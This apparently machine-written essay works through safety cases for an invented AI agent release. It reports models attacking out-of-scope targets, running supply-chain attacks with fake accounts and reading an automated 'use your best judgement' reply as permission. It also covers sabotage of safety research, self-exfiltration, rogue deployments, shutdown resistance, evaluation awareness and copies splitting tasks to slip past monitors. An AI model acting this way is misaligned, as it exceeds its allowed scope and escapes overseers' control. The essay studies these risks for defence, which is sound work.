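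The test doesn't show that either model could break into a company with a competent security team. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most companies, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. But nearly all these caveats concern the defences. An inability argument has to work without safeguards, so testing without them was the right way to examine it, and the argument holds only if the model fails.

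The results also weaken two other parts of the template. Its branch for novel attacks relies on monitoring after release, and Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no language model had yet led to such an attack. In Zero Energy, the models devised new techniques when they faced unfamiliar problems. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a developer that reviewed its logs every morning might not learn of an attack until long after it had finished.

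An inability argument also has to hold for the whole deployment window, including any improvements to the model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. If specialists can be that wrong about their own test, a developer should not rely on a similar forecast to show that a model will stay safe for six months.

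Inability arguments still suit small models that fail even basic exercises. The invented agent is used to write code, so its developer should assume it could carry out a serious attack.

### Whether the agent would attack without being asked

The developer might still argue that the agent is too well behaved to attack anyone unless told to. In an earlier experiment, the AI Security Institute gave models a security test with a limited scope and watched whether they attacked anything outside it. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the whole exercise ran in a sealed environment without internet access, and that the institute gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts.

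GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. Astra invented identities, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and got its code into simulated open-source projects. The institute had again switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, so its result is less informative than the other two.

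Confusion about the rules may explain some of this. The institute therefore rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other targets. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

Astra also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. Nobody knows how often it would have attacked if the reply had been "no". The developer of the invented release can apply this lesson by having its software refuse any request for permission until a person has read it.

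The main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The institute still thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

An evaluator should not use 29.2% in the safety case as the chance of an attack, because it applies only to a situation the institute chose. Suppose the invented agent does a million tasks in six months, encounters a similar situation in one task out of 10,000, and attacks as often as Astra did. It would start about 29 attacks. If the developer's controls had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 25%. These figures are invented, but they show why a claim of good behaviour needs far stronger evidence than a low percentage in a test.

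The developer's main remaining argument is that its controls work. It has to assume that a customer or a copy of the agent will try the best attack available, and then show that the classifiers, network restrictions and monitoring would stop it. Controls can also fail without the developer noticing. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had overlooked for eleven months. The developer should therefore test its controls before and throughout the deployment window.

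The earlier draft of the cyber outcome began only when homes lost electricity or water. For an agent this capable, the developer should choose an earlier event:

"During the six months, no copy of the agent, with or without a person's instructions, will gain administrator control of a computer system that runs an electricity, water, hospital or emergency service, unless the operator has agreed in writing. Nor will any copy put hidden code that would give someone such control into software these services use."

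The exception for written permission allows customers to pay the agent to test their own defences. The second sentence covers supply-chain attacks, where the damage may come months later. "Administrator's control" is also close to what the models had to achieve in Zero Energy, so the developer can test for the outcome almost directly. A customer could still use the agent to rob a bank without making the claim false. If the developer thinks such a theft could cause more than $1 billion in damage, it should add banks and payment systems to the list of services.

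### Sabotage inside the company

Some copies of the invented agent will work inside the company that made it. Anthropic's risk reports on its own models describe the danger that a model trusted with powerful tools inside an organisation could use them, on its own initiative, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, it might alter the results of safety research.

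The reports divide this danger into eight pathways, which thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Each appears below in general terms, with an event that engineers could look for.

| Pathway | What engineers could look for |
|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, across the board | No single event, only a pattern of weaker work on safety than on other tasks |
| Undermining one particular piece of safety research | A result that changes when someone repeats the work without the agent |
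| Hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to use | Code that does something its description leaves out |
| Corrupting the data that trains later models | Data in a training run that nobody approved |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating independently | The weights leave the approved servers, which is already the first outcome on the list |
| Running inside the company without anyone's knowledge | A copy that is missing from the monitoring records |
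| Undermining research at another AI developer | The same events, in a customer's systems |
| Undermining decisions in a major government | Perhaps nothing, because bad advice may look like poor judgement |

Anthropic called the whole group "sabotage" in February 2026 but had renamed it "misalignment in high-stakes settings" by August. The new name fits the argument in the report but is further from anything observable. Anthropic defines misalignment as a hidden property of a computation inside the model, and says the computation "need not be observable". A developer can reason about that property, but it should define its unacceptable outcomes in terms of the tampering.

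### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic's latest report, from August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. One of them, known only as Model 2, seems to be more powerful than Anthropic's best released models, and the company does not plan to release it. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

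Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving traces. Finding no sabotage is good evidence that there was none only if the models could not have hidden it. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail without the first.

Anthropic also claims that it would probably catch and limit most harmful behaviour in time. According to thezvi's summary, the reasoning is that to succeed once, a model would have to think about sabotage so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. If monitoring caught half of all attempts, and each attempt was independent of the others, a model that tried ten times would have about one chance in a thousand of going unnoticed. But if the model tries only where it knows nobody is looking, ten attempts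 are no riskier than one. Anthropic also reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first scan for break-ins by its models during tests missed one of four.

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the ratings while doubting some of the support for them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and a safety case written before a release cannot use evidence of this kind.

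Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only the company's own document can check whether its reasoning is coherent, but they can't find evidence the company omitted from it.

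thezvi has a further objection that affects the wording of an outcome. Anthropic's threat model includes deliberate harm by a model and excludes careless code and honest mistakes. In thezvi's view, most of the damage in this summer's incidents at OpenAI was incidental, including damage to the company's training process. A safety test that wrongly passes a dangerous model does the same harm whether the agent rigged it or made an error. The developer also has no reliable way to read the agent's intentions, so the outcome is better without them:

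"During the six months, no copy of the agent will make a change that its written description leaves out and that reverses the result of a safety test, disables an alarm, or adds unapproved data to a training run."

An engineer can check most of this by undoing a change and rerunning the test. The developer will sometimes have to report an innocent bug as a failure of the claim, because if a bug that reverses the result of a safety test gets past review, deliberate sabotage could have got past it too.

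The wording doesn't cover an agent that does poor safety research. The developer could compare the agent's safety work with its work on other problems of similar difficulty, but should admit that this comparison would miss a small difference. The developer can avoid the last two pathways in the table by not selling the agent to other AI developers or to national governments during the six months. If it does want to sell to them, its safety case must address those pathways too.

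### Three definitions of loss of control

California's SB 53, the EU Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report 2026 all address loss of control, but each describes something different.

| Source | What counts | Where it stops short of an observable event |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A model evades the control of its developer or user and so contributes to a catastrophe | The law doesn't define "evading", and the catastrophe comes too late to be useful |
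| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | An ability can disappear without anyone noticing until they need it |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with little or no prospect of regaining it | Nobody can know at the time whether people will regain control |

Suppose 40 copies of the agent keep running for two days after an engineer orders them to stop, until another engineer finds them on a forgotten machine and switches them off. Under SB 53 this is not a catastrophe, because there were no casualties and no great damage. It doesn't fit the International AI Safety Report's definition either, since people regained control. It probably does fit the EU Code's, though one could argue that a two-day delay is not the loss of an ability. A developer would still want its safety case to rule out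 this kind of event.

SB 53's incident reporting rules come closer to such an event. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test of that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They must report it even if no one is hurt. But they still have to judge whether their own model was deceptive and how much the risk has risen.

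METR has studied a more easily recognised event, the "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an apparently machine-generated summary of METR's work, METR examined agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 and concluded that they could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. The assessment did not cover more indirect ways in which AI systems might weaken human control.

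A model that accepts a shutdown when it suspects a test may not accept one in real use. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that this suspicion rose sharply in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, including resistance to shutdown. Unannounced shutdowns of copies doing real work would be better evidence, although customers will dislike the interruptions.

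The developer could word the outcome like this:

"During the six months, no copy of the agent will still be running ten minutes after the developer's written rules require it to stop, and no copy will run for more than an hour without appearing in the monitoring records."

The ten minutes start when the rules require a stop, even if nobody has ordered one. Otherwise the claim would still hold if a duty engineer saw too little of the problem to act, or a manager hesitated to switch off a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues list that hesitation among the defeaters of their own template. The cause of the delay doesn't matter either. If a broken network connection keeps the agent running, the developer still can't stop it when necessary.

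This outcome leaves out gradual loss of control, in which a company comes to depend on its agents so heavily that nobody would dare write a rule requiring the agents to stop. No event within six months would mark that change, so the developer should list it among the harms the safety case doesn't address.

### Automated AI research

AI companies include automated AI research in their policies because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and needs six weeks to review its safety. If agents speed up research so that a new model is ready every six weeks, each review ends just as the next has to begin, and any delay leaves a model without a finished review. Agents would also be doing more of the work, so the people who might notice a flaw would understand less of it. Anthropic's concerns include shifts of power within or between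 countries, as well as humans losing control of AI.

Automated research is not in itself a harm, since an agent that speeds up the development of dangerous models could also speed up work on making them safe. A policy can treat automated research as a warning that stronger safeguards are needed, but a developer that sells a research agent can't argue in its safety case that such research "will not happen".

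METR's reviews show how hard such a threshold is to apply. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the August report and a large amount of unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer should not base a claim on a threshold if well-informed reviewers can't say for certain whether a model has crossed it.

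Tests have not settled the question either. The commentary on Anthropic's August report notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. On a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, thezvi reports 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Such figures help a company follow a trend, but no particular percentage shows that something has gone wrong.

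For the invented release, an event in the company's own procedures can stand in for the capability:

"During the six months, no model that copies of the agent helped to design or train will be deployed, inside or outside the company, before a named person has approved a separate safety case for it."

This also enforces the developer's earlier condition that any new model built with the agent's help gets its own safety case. The event belongs under tampering on the developer's list, next to unapproved training runs, even though a hurried manager is as likely as the agent to cause it.

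Even when a safety case defines the unacceptable outcome, a manager may still approve a poor case because the next model is already waiting. The developer should therefore record how long each review takes and how soon the next model arrives, and reopen the safety case if reviews begin to fall behind.

### Outcomes that need many copies

A single copy of a model could cause any of the outcomes described so far. The last step in the framework from Clymer and colleagues is to look for outcomes that arise only when subsystems interact. They give millions of copies of one model as an example of a macrosystem, so this step needs serious attention.

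Copies of an AI might divide up a forbidden task. For example, one could map a hospital's network for a report, another could write a tool that tests passwords, and a third could run the tool as part of a routine check. Monitoring software that reads each copy's work separately might find nothing wrong. The danger is no longer speculative, since Eastern Eye reports that more than 1,000 agents took part in one incident this year.

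Copies may also check each other's work. Suppose one copy in 1,000 writes harmful code, and a second copy that reviews the code misses the problem one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, harmful code gets through one time in 100,000. But both copies have the same weights, so whatever led the first to write the code may lead the second to approve it. In the worst case, the reviewer approves all the harmful code and the rate is still one in 1,000. A developer that multiplies the two figures could underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

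The number of copies alone can also overwhelm human review, even if no copy plans it. If the developer's staff can examine 200 alerts a day and the copies set off 5,000, staff will see only 4% of them. A change that makes every copy slightly more likely to take risks could have this effect.

The developer could add a separate outcome for coordination:

"During the six months, no group of copies will use a channel the developer does not monitor to divide up work that no person assigned to them."

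It fits under the fifth outcome on the list, next to evading monitoring. Engineers can look for it by searching shared files, code comments and network traffic for messages between copies, but they may miss messages disguised as ordinary work.

Identical copies can also reach the same plan without communicating. The developer should therefore apply every outcome on its list to "one or more copies, acting together or separately", so that a harmful result counts however many copies contributed to it. A person or a different model should check any copy's work that needs checking, and the developer should measure how often the copy and the checker miss the same fault before claiming that the check adds anything.

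## Attaching tests and a share of the acceptable risk to each outcome

Once the developer has worded the outcomes on its list, it needs a test for each one and a limit on how likely that outcome can be before the agent is too dangerous to release.

### From an outcome to a test

Clymer and colleagues get from an outcome to a test in two moves, first to a strategy for causing the outcome and then to a proxy task, a safe test that a model must be able to pass to carry out the strategy. Their three examples, slightly shortened, are:

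| Unacceptable outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI systems to develop a biological weapon | They ask a chatbot for detailed instructions | Answer more than 50% of a set of questions about such weapons correctly |
| AI systems acquire destructive power by themselves | They survive and copy themselves on the internet, at a profit, until they are rich | Set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, using a browser |
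| AI systems exfiltrate the weights of more powerful, misaligned systems | They break into the developer's servers through the network | Find weaknesses in a login system, given the relevant information |

A model that can't open an account is unlikely to run a profitable online business, but passing that test doesn't show that the model could run one. Proxy tasks are often much easier than the strategy they test for, so if a model fails even the easy versions, the developer can claim what Clymer and colleagues call a margin of safety.

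An AI system that couldn't open an account might steal money instead, so failing the proxy task rules out only one strategy for causing the outcome. The 50% pass mark is also arbitrary, since a model that scores only 45% might still answer the questions that matter to a terrorist. The developer should list several strategies for each outcome and check that each proxy task is a necessary step.

A model can also fail a task it is able to do. Clymer and colleagues want testers to train the model on examples of people doing the task, but they admit that nobody understands well when this works. There may be too few examples, or they may show a different method from the one the model would use. A very advanced model might also resist the training. Clymer and colleagues consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because reinforcement learning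 can only reward successes the model happens to produce.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that Barrett and colleagues formally weighed the evidence for an inability argument from Google DeepMind. They found that the proxy tasks gave only weak confirmation of its stronger claims, that the model lacked basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human. Neither ability was adequately defined, and without an adequate definition a tester can't choose a good proxy task.

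### Which of the 2024 tests models now pass

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes in any environment they were likely to be in. Their three tasks were illustrations without fixed questions or scoring, so no model has an official score on them. Results on similar tests suggest that the strongest models of 2026 would pass all three.

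- **Biology questions.** GPT-6 Astra answered most of a set of risky biology questions correctly, even though it refused more than a quarter of them.
- **Opening an account.** This is the least certain of the three. Models now succeed in over 60% of the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests. Opening an account should be easier than most of those, although an identity check might still stop a model.
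- **Login weaknesses.** Two models solved the institute's Zero Energy test, which is much harder than finding weaknesses in a system someone has described.

A developer's assessment of these abilities can also change quickly. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber capability. Two weeks later, the company classified Astra as Critical. A developer with a six-month window should therefore decide in advance which new results would lead it to reopen its safety case.

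If the invented agent passes these tasks too, its developer will probably have to argue about safeguards or behaviour instead of weakness.

### How the wording decides which argument fits

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types and illustrate them with reasons to believe that a diamond is safe from a robber. The robber may be an infant who is unable to steal it, may be in jail, or may be unwilling to steal. If none of these applies, the head of a security firm may vouch that the diamond is safe.

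| Type | What the developer claims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting | Useful systems tend to have dangerous abilities |
| Control | The system could not cause the outcome given the restrictions on it | Testers have to find plans as good as those of the system or its users |
| Trustworthiness | The system would not cause the outcome even if it could | Good behaviour in tests may not last in real use |
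| Deference | AI advisers that are at least as reliable as human experts judge the system safe | Somebody has to show that the advisers are honest |

They expect developers to move down this table as AI systems become more capable. But the wording of an outcome can rule out an argument however capable the system is. Consider three claims about the same danger:

- "The agent could not copy its weights out of any company's network." Only an inability argument can support this. The developer's own controls are irrelevant, because the claim covers networks that don't have them.
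- "The agent will not copy its weights out of the developer's servers." An argument from inability, control or trustworthiness could support this.
- "The agent will not try to copy its weights." A control argument doesn't help much here, because most controls stop attempts from succeeding and do nothing to prevent them.

The developer's actual wording covers any person or AI system and includes accidents. Evidence that the agent is well behaved can therefore support only part of the claim, because the agent's good behavior does not stop a thief. Similarly, the shutdown outcome requires evidence of control, because the developer has to show that it can stop every copy within ten minutes even if the network fails.

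Arguments from control and trustworthiness also depend on keeping the weights secure, as most of the developer's safeguards do.

The developer may eventually have to defer to AI advisers on the tampering outcome. If copies of the agent produce thousands of pages of research a day, people won't be able to check whether a change has reversed the result of a safety test. The developer could ask advisers that aren't copies of the agent to check, but it would then need a trustworthiness argument for them.

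Real safety arguments mix these types. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitoring software that inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators. This is a control measure, but an argument that relies on it also needs evidence that the investigators are trustworthy. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access.

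### Splitting a risk of 0.1%

Suppose the developer adopts the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention as a possible limit for one deployment window. It can divide this limit among the outcomes. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Share of the limit (percentage points) | Assumed chance that the outcome leads to catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance of the outcome |
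|---|---|---|---|
| Weight exfiltration | 0.02 | 1 in 20 | 0.4% |
| Weapons | 0.03 | 1 in 2 | 0.06% |
| Cyberattack | 0.02 | 1 in 10 | 0.2% |
| Loss of control | 0.02 | 1 in 50 | 1% |
| Unlisted risk | 0.01 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| **Total** | **0.10** | | |

"Loss of control" has to cover three outcomes on the developer's list: tampering, evading monitoring or shutdown, and a customer's use of the agent to run safety-critical equipment. The customer's decision has little to do with losing control of an AI system, but it still needs a share of the acceptable risk. Setting the share for unlisted outcomes is a separate problem, and the right size depends on how hard the developer has looked for missing outcomes.

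The last column comes from the inequality that connects the list to the top claim. Each outcome adds its own chance multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe, so its acceptable chance is its share of the acceptable risk divided by the chance that it leads to catastrophe. For exfiltration, 0.02% divided by one in twenty is 0.4%. If one exfiltration in two led to catastrophe, the acceptable chance would fall to 0.04%, and the developer would need security ten times better even though its servers and the thieves were the same.

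There is hardly any evidence for choosing between those ratios. RAND counted one or arguably two permanent leaks of leading models, with no known catastrophe as a result. If the true ratio were one in twenty, two leaks would both be harmless about 90% of the time, compared with 25% if it were one in two. This favours the lower ratio only slightly, and the leaked models were far weaker than the invented agent.

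The split also shows how far the developer is from being able to defend its claim when the thief is a state. In an earlier example, a determined state had a 2.6% chance of stealing the weights in six months, even from a company with the highest level of security. If one theft in twenty led to catastrophe, this would add a 0.13% chance of catastrophe, more than the limit for all outcomes together. To stay within the exfiltration share, the developer would have to show that fewer than one such theft in 130 would lead to catastrophe.

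The method doesn't determine how large each share should be. It makes sense to give more to outcomes that are hard to make less likely, so weapons get the largest share here. The developer should choose the shares before it sees the test results. It may later move part of an unused share to another outcome without raising the total, but it should record the change and the reasons for it. Otherwise, the developer could quietly use a doubtful low estimate for one outcome to excuse a failed test on another.

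### From a share to a pass mark

The developer could use the laboratory trial with novices to turn the weapons share into a pass mark. In the earlier example, 20 groups tried to make a weapon, and the agent's help brought the chance that at least one succeeded to between 1.4% and 2.6%. The share allows only 0.06%. If every group tried to use the agent, the safeguards would have to deny material help to roughly 96% to 98% of them. The developer could recruit teams of testers with similar skills and check that no more than 2% to 4% of them get material help. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 70 to 130 teams, none of which gets material help.

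For an agent that acts alone, Clymer and colleagues separate two probabilities: that the agent makes at least one competent attempt during the window, and that an attempt then succeeds before the developer catches one. If the attempts are independent, the latter is:

P(success) ÷ [P(caught) + P(success)]

Attempts that fail unnoticed drop out of the formula because the agent can simply try again. Suppose the developer reserves 0.1% of its 0.4% for exfiltration by the agent itself, and its monitoring catches 90% of attempts. The number of tests it needs then depends on what it assumes about the agent's behaviour:

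- If it assumes that the agent will certainly try, as a control argument does, no more than about 0.09% of attempts may succeed. Showing this would take about 3,300 test runs without a success.
- If it has good evidence that the chance of any attempt is at most 10%, about 0.9% of attempts may succeed. This would take about 330 runs.

A typical run of Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the tests would cost about $550,000 in the first case and $55,000 in the second. Evidence of good behaviour can greatly reduce the testing needed, but if that evidence is wrong, the pass mark may be ten times too lenient.

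The attempts are not really independent either, since an agent that fails unnoticed may learn how the controls work. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the agent a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

### Why the simple formula for many copies fails

If each of a million copies has a one-in-a-billion chance of achieving an unacceptable outcome, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* gives a chance of about 0.1% that at least one succeeds. Clymer and colleagues reject the formula for "several reasons" but explain only one, that a developer will react to a failed attempt. In their most extreme example, the developer withdraws all its AI systems after a single clear attempt and keeps them offline until evaluators approve the safety case again.

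OpenAI has reacted in a similar but milder way. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

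Reactions like these make the simple formula too pessimistic, but it can also be far too optimistic. Nobody can measure a chance of one in a billion directly, and a developer that infers it from the good behaviour of separate copies may overlook a flaw they share. A one in a thousand chance that training gave every copy a hidden flaw that leads to an unacceptable outcome would alone bring the probability of such an outcome to 0.1%.

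A quick reaction also doesn't help much if the copies act together. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 30% chance of being caught. If the copies try one at a time and the developer stops them all after catching one, the chance that any attempt succeeds is about 3%. If a thousand copies try at the same moment and their chances of success are independent, at least one is almost certain to succeed. The developer therefore has to estimate the chance of a coordinated attempt separately.

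### What 0.1% adds up to

A developer that renews its safety case every six months, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each time, has a total risk of about 2% over ten years (1 − 0.999²⁰). For five such developers, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in that time is about 9.5% if their risks are independent. They are probably not independent, since companies use similar methods and face the same attackers. Shared weaknesses would make the chance of at least one catastrophe somewhat lower than 9.5%, but would make it more likely that several developers cause one.

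No single safety case would show this total. A regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers. If it accepted a combined 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years from five developers, each could pose a risk of only about 0.01% per six months, a tenth of the limit in the example.

Some proposed limits are much stricter, such as Buhl and colleagues' example of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A limit of 0.1% per six months allows about 20,000 times as much risk, though both figures are only illustrations. A developer could not show by testing alone that it had met the stricter limit, and Buhl and colleagues accept that early safety cases may have to use verbal or indirect objectives instead.

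They also describe how other industries divide risk into three regions. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below a lower limit, the company doesn't have to reduce it further. In between, the company has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. If the developer of the invented release adopted this scheme, it would still have to add any reasonable safeguard it had left out, even if its estimate was just under 0.1%.

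### Less tolerance for worse harm

A single limit applies equally to an attack that kills 60 people and one that kills a million. Clymer and colleagues advise setting lower limits for worse harms, and they cite a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, as support. Its rows are five levels of likelihood, from "extremely improbable" (1) to "frequent" (5), and its columns are five levels of severity, from "negligible" (E) to "catastrophic" (A). An analyst places each risk in one of the 25 cells, such as 2A for an improbable catastrophe. The more severe the outcome, the lower the likelihood at which its cell is marked unacceptable.

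For AI, Clymer and colleagues imagine a scale that runs from 10 to 100 deaths up to the total disempowerment of humanity. The hypothetical release has separate thresholds at 50 deaths or serious injuries and at 1,000 deaths. If the developer counts the lower threshold as 50 deaths, a 0.1% chance of reaching it means an average of 0.05 deaths per window. To keep the same average at 1,000 deaths, the limit would have to be 0.005%. A limit of 0.01% would be a tenth of the limit at the lower threshold but would allow twice as many deaths on average. For a million deaths, the limit would be one in 20 million.

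A matrix is easier to use than these calculations, since people can often agree that something is "improbable" when they can't agree on a number. But two risks in the same cell may differ greatly in likelihood, and the matrix doesn't add up risks. Ten risks could each fall in an acceptable cell even though their total is unacceptable. The developer could use a matrix to set its limits for different levels of harm and then divide each limit among the outcomes.

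However, a severe outcome is not necessarily a likely one. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once people consider human extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems tolerable. It recommends examining capability, likelihood and consequence separately. The example it follows is the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. They could use well-tested physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory of when a model will misbehave.

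### Whether the numbers mean anything

AI companies mostly avoid such numbers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits that would restrict capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first limit should prioritize how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI says it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

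The argument for using numbers is that verbal standards hide disagreement. Two managers can both call a risk "low" when one means 1% and the other means 0.01%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a safety case usually makes a yes-or-no claim, so the decision-maker still needs to know how confident to be in it. Expressing that confidence as a probability could show which doubts matter most and when the developer has done enough work.

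Such a probability is usually a degree of belief. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting from experts' estimates and updating them as test results arrive. It describes five levels of analysis, from identifying the worst case to drawing a family of curves that show the probability of different amounts of harm and the confidence in each estimate. The split above has only one number per outcome, which is much less detailed than those curves.

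A recent attempt to do better shows how uncertain the results can be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a way to turn a model's test scores into estimates of risk. Experts estimate individually what each level of ability would mean in the real world, discuss their answers and then revise them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they estimated four things:

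- how many attackers there are;
- how often each one attacks;
- how likely an attack is to succeed;
- how much damage a successful attack does.

Murray and colleagues combined these to get the expected damage per year, with and without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model that played five different experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated damage.

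The human and simulated experts both worked on the ransomware scenario, so Murray and colleagues could compare them. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates. A minority of very high estimates raised the average of the humans' results above the range that contained the middle half of them.

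Some of the errors had little to do with cyberattacks. One human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the starting value. In two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the total damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges those simulated experts gave, which lowered the average. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see exactly where they disagreed, which a verbal rating would not allow.

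If experts disagreed tenfold about the invented release, with one group putting the chance of exfiltration at 0.1% and another at 1%, the agent would meet the 0.4% limit on the first estimate but not on the second. Averaging the estimates would hide this disagreement. The developer should either require the upper end of the range to fall within the limit or tell the decision-maker that the safety case depends on which experts are right.

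*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system with a risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the organisation's threshold is 0.25. The comparison is easy to make, but it includes neither a range nor an explanation of what a score of 0.18 would mean in the world. The paper also warns that statistical arguments are sensitive to the choice of measure, biased data and assumptions of independence.

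An estimate can also depend heavily on how likely the whole argument is to be wrong. Suppose the developer argues that the chance of exfiltration is 0.1%, but the chance would be 5% if the argument contained a serious mistake. An evaluator who is 95% sure that it contains no such mistake should put the overall chance at about 0.35%, just inside the limit. One who is only 90% sure should put it at 0.59%, which is outside. More test runs of the same kind would hardly change either figure. Asking another team to look for a mistake might, and the developer should do that before trying to reduce its estimate from 0.1% to 0.05%.

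## Finding outcomes the list has missed

Another team could check every argument in the safety case for the invented release, find no mistakes, and approve an agent that later causes a catastrophe. Even if the weights stay on the servers, nobody builds a weapon, and every copy stops on command, people could die in an event that nobody listed. The only false statement in the diagram would then be the assumption that nearly every route to a catastrophe passes through a listed outcome, and the developer has no test for that assumption.

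### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had recently accepted a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the danger. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and they had treated the safety case as paperwork.

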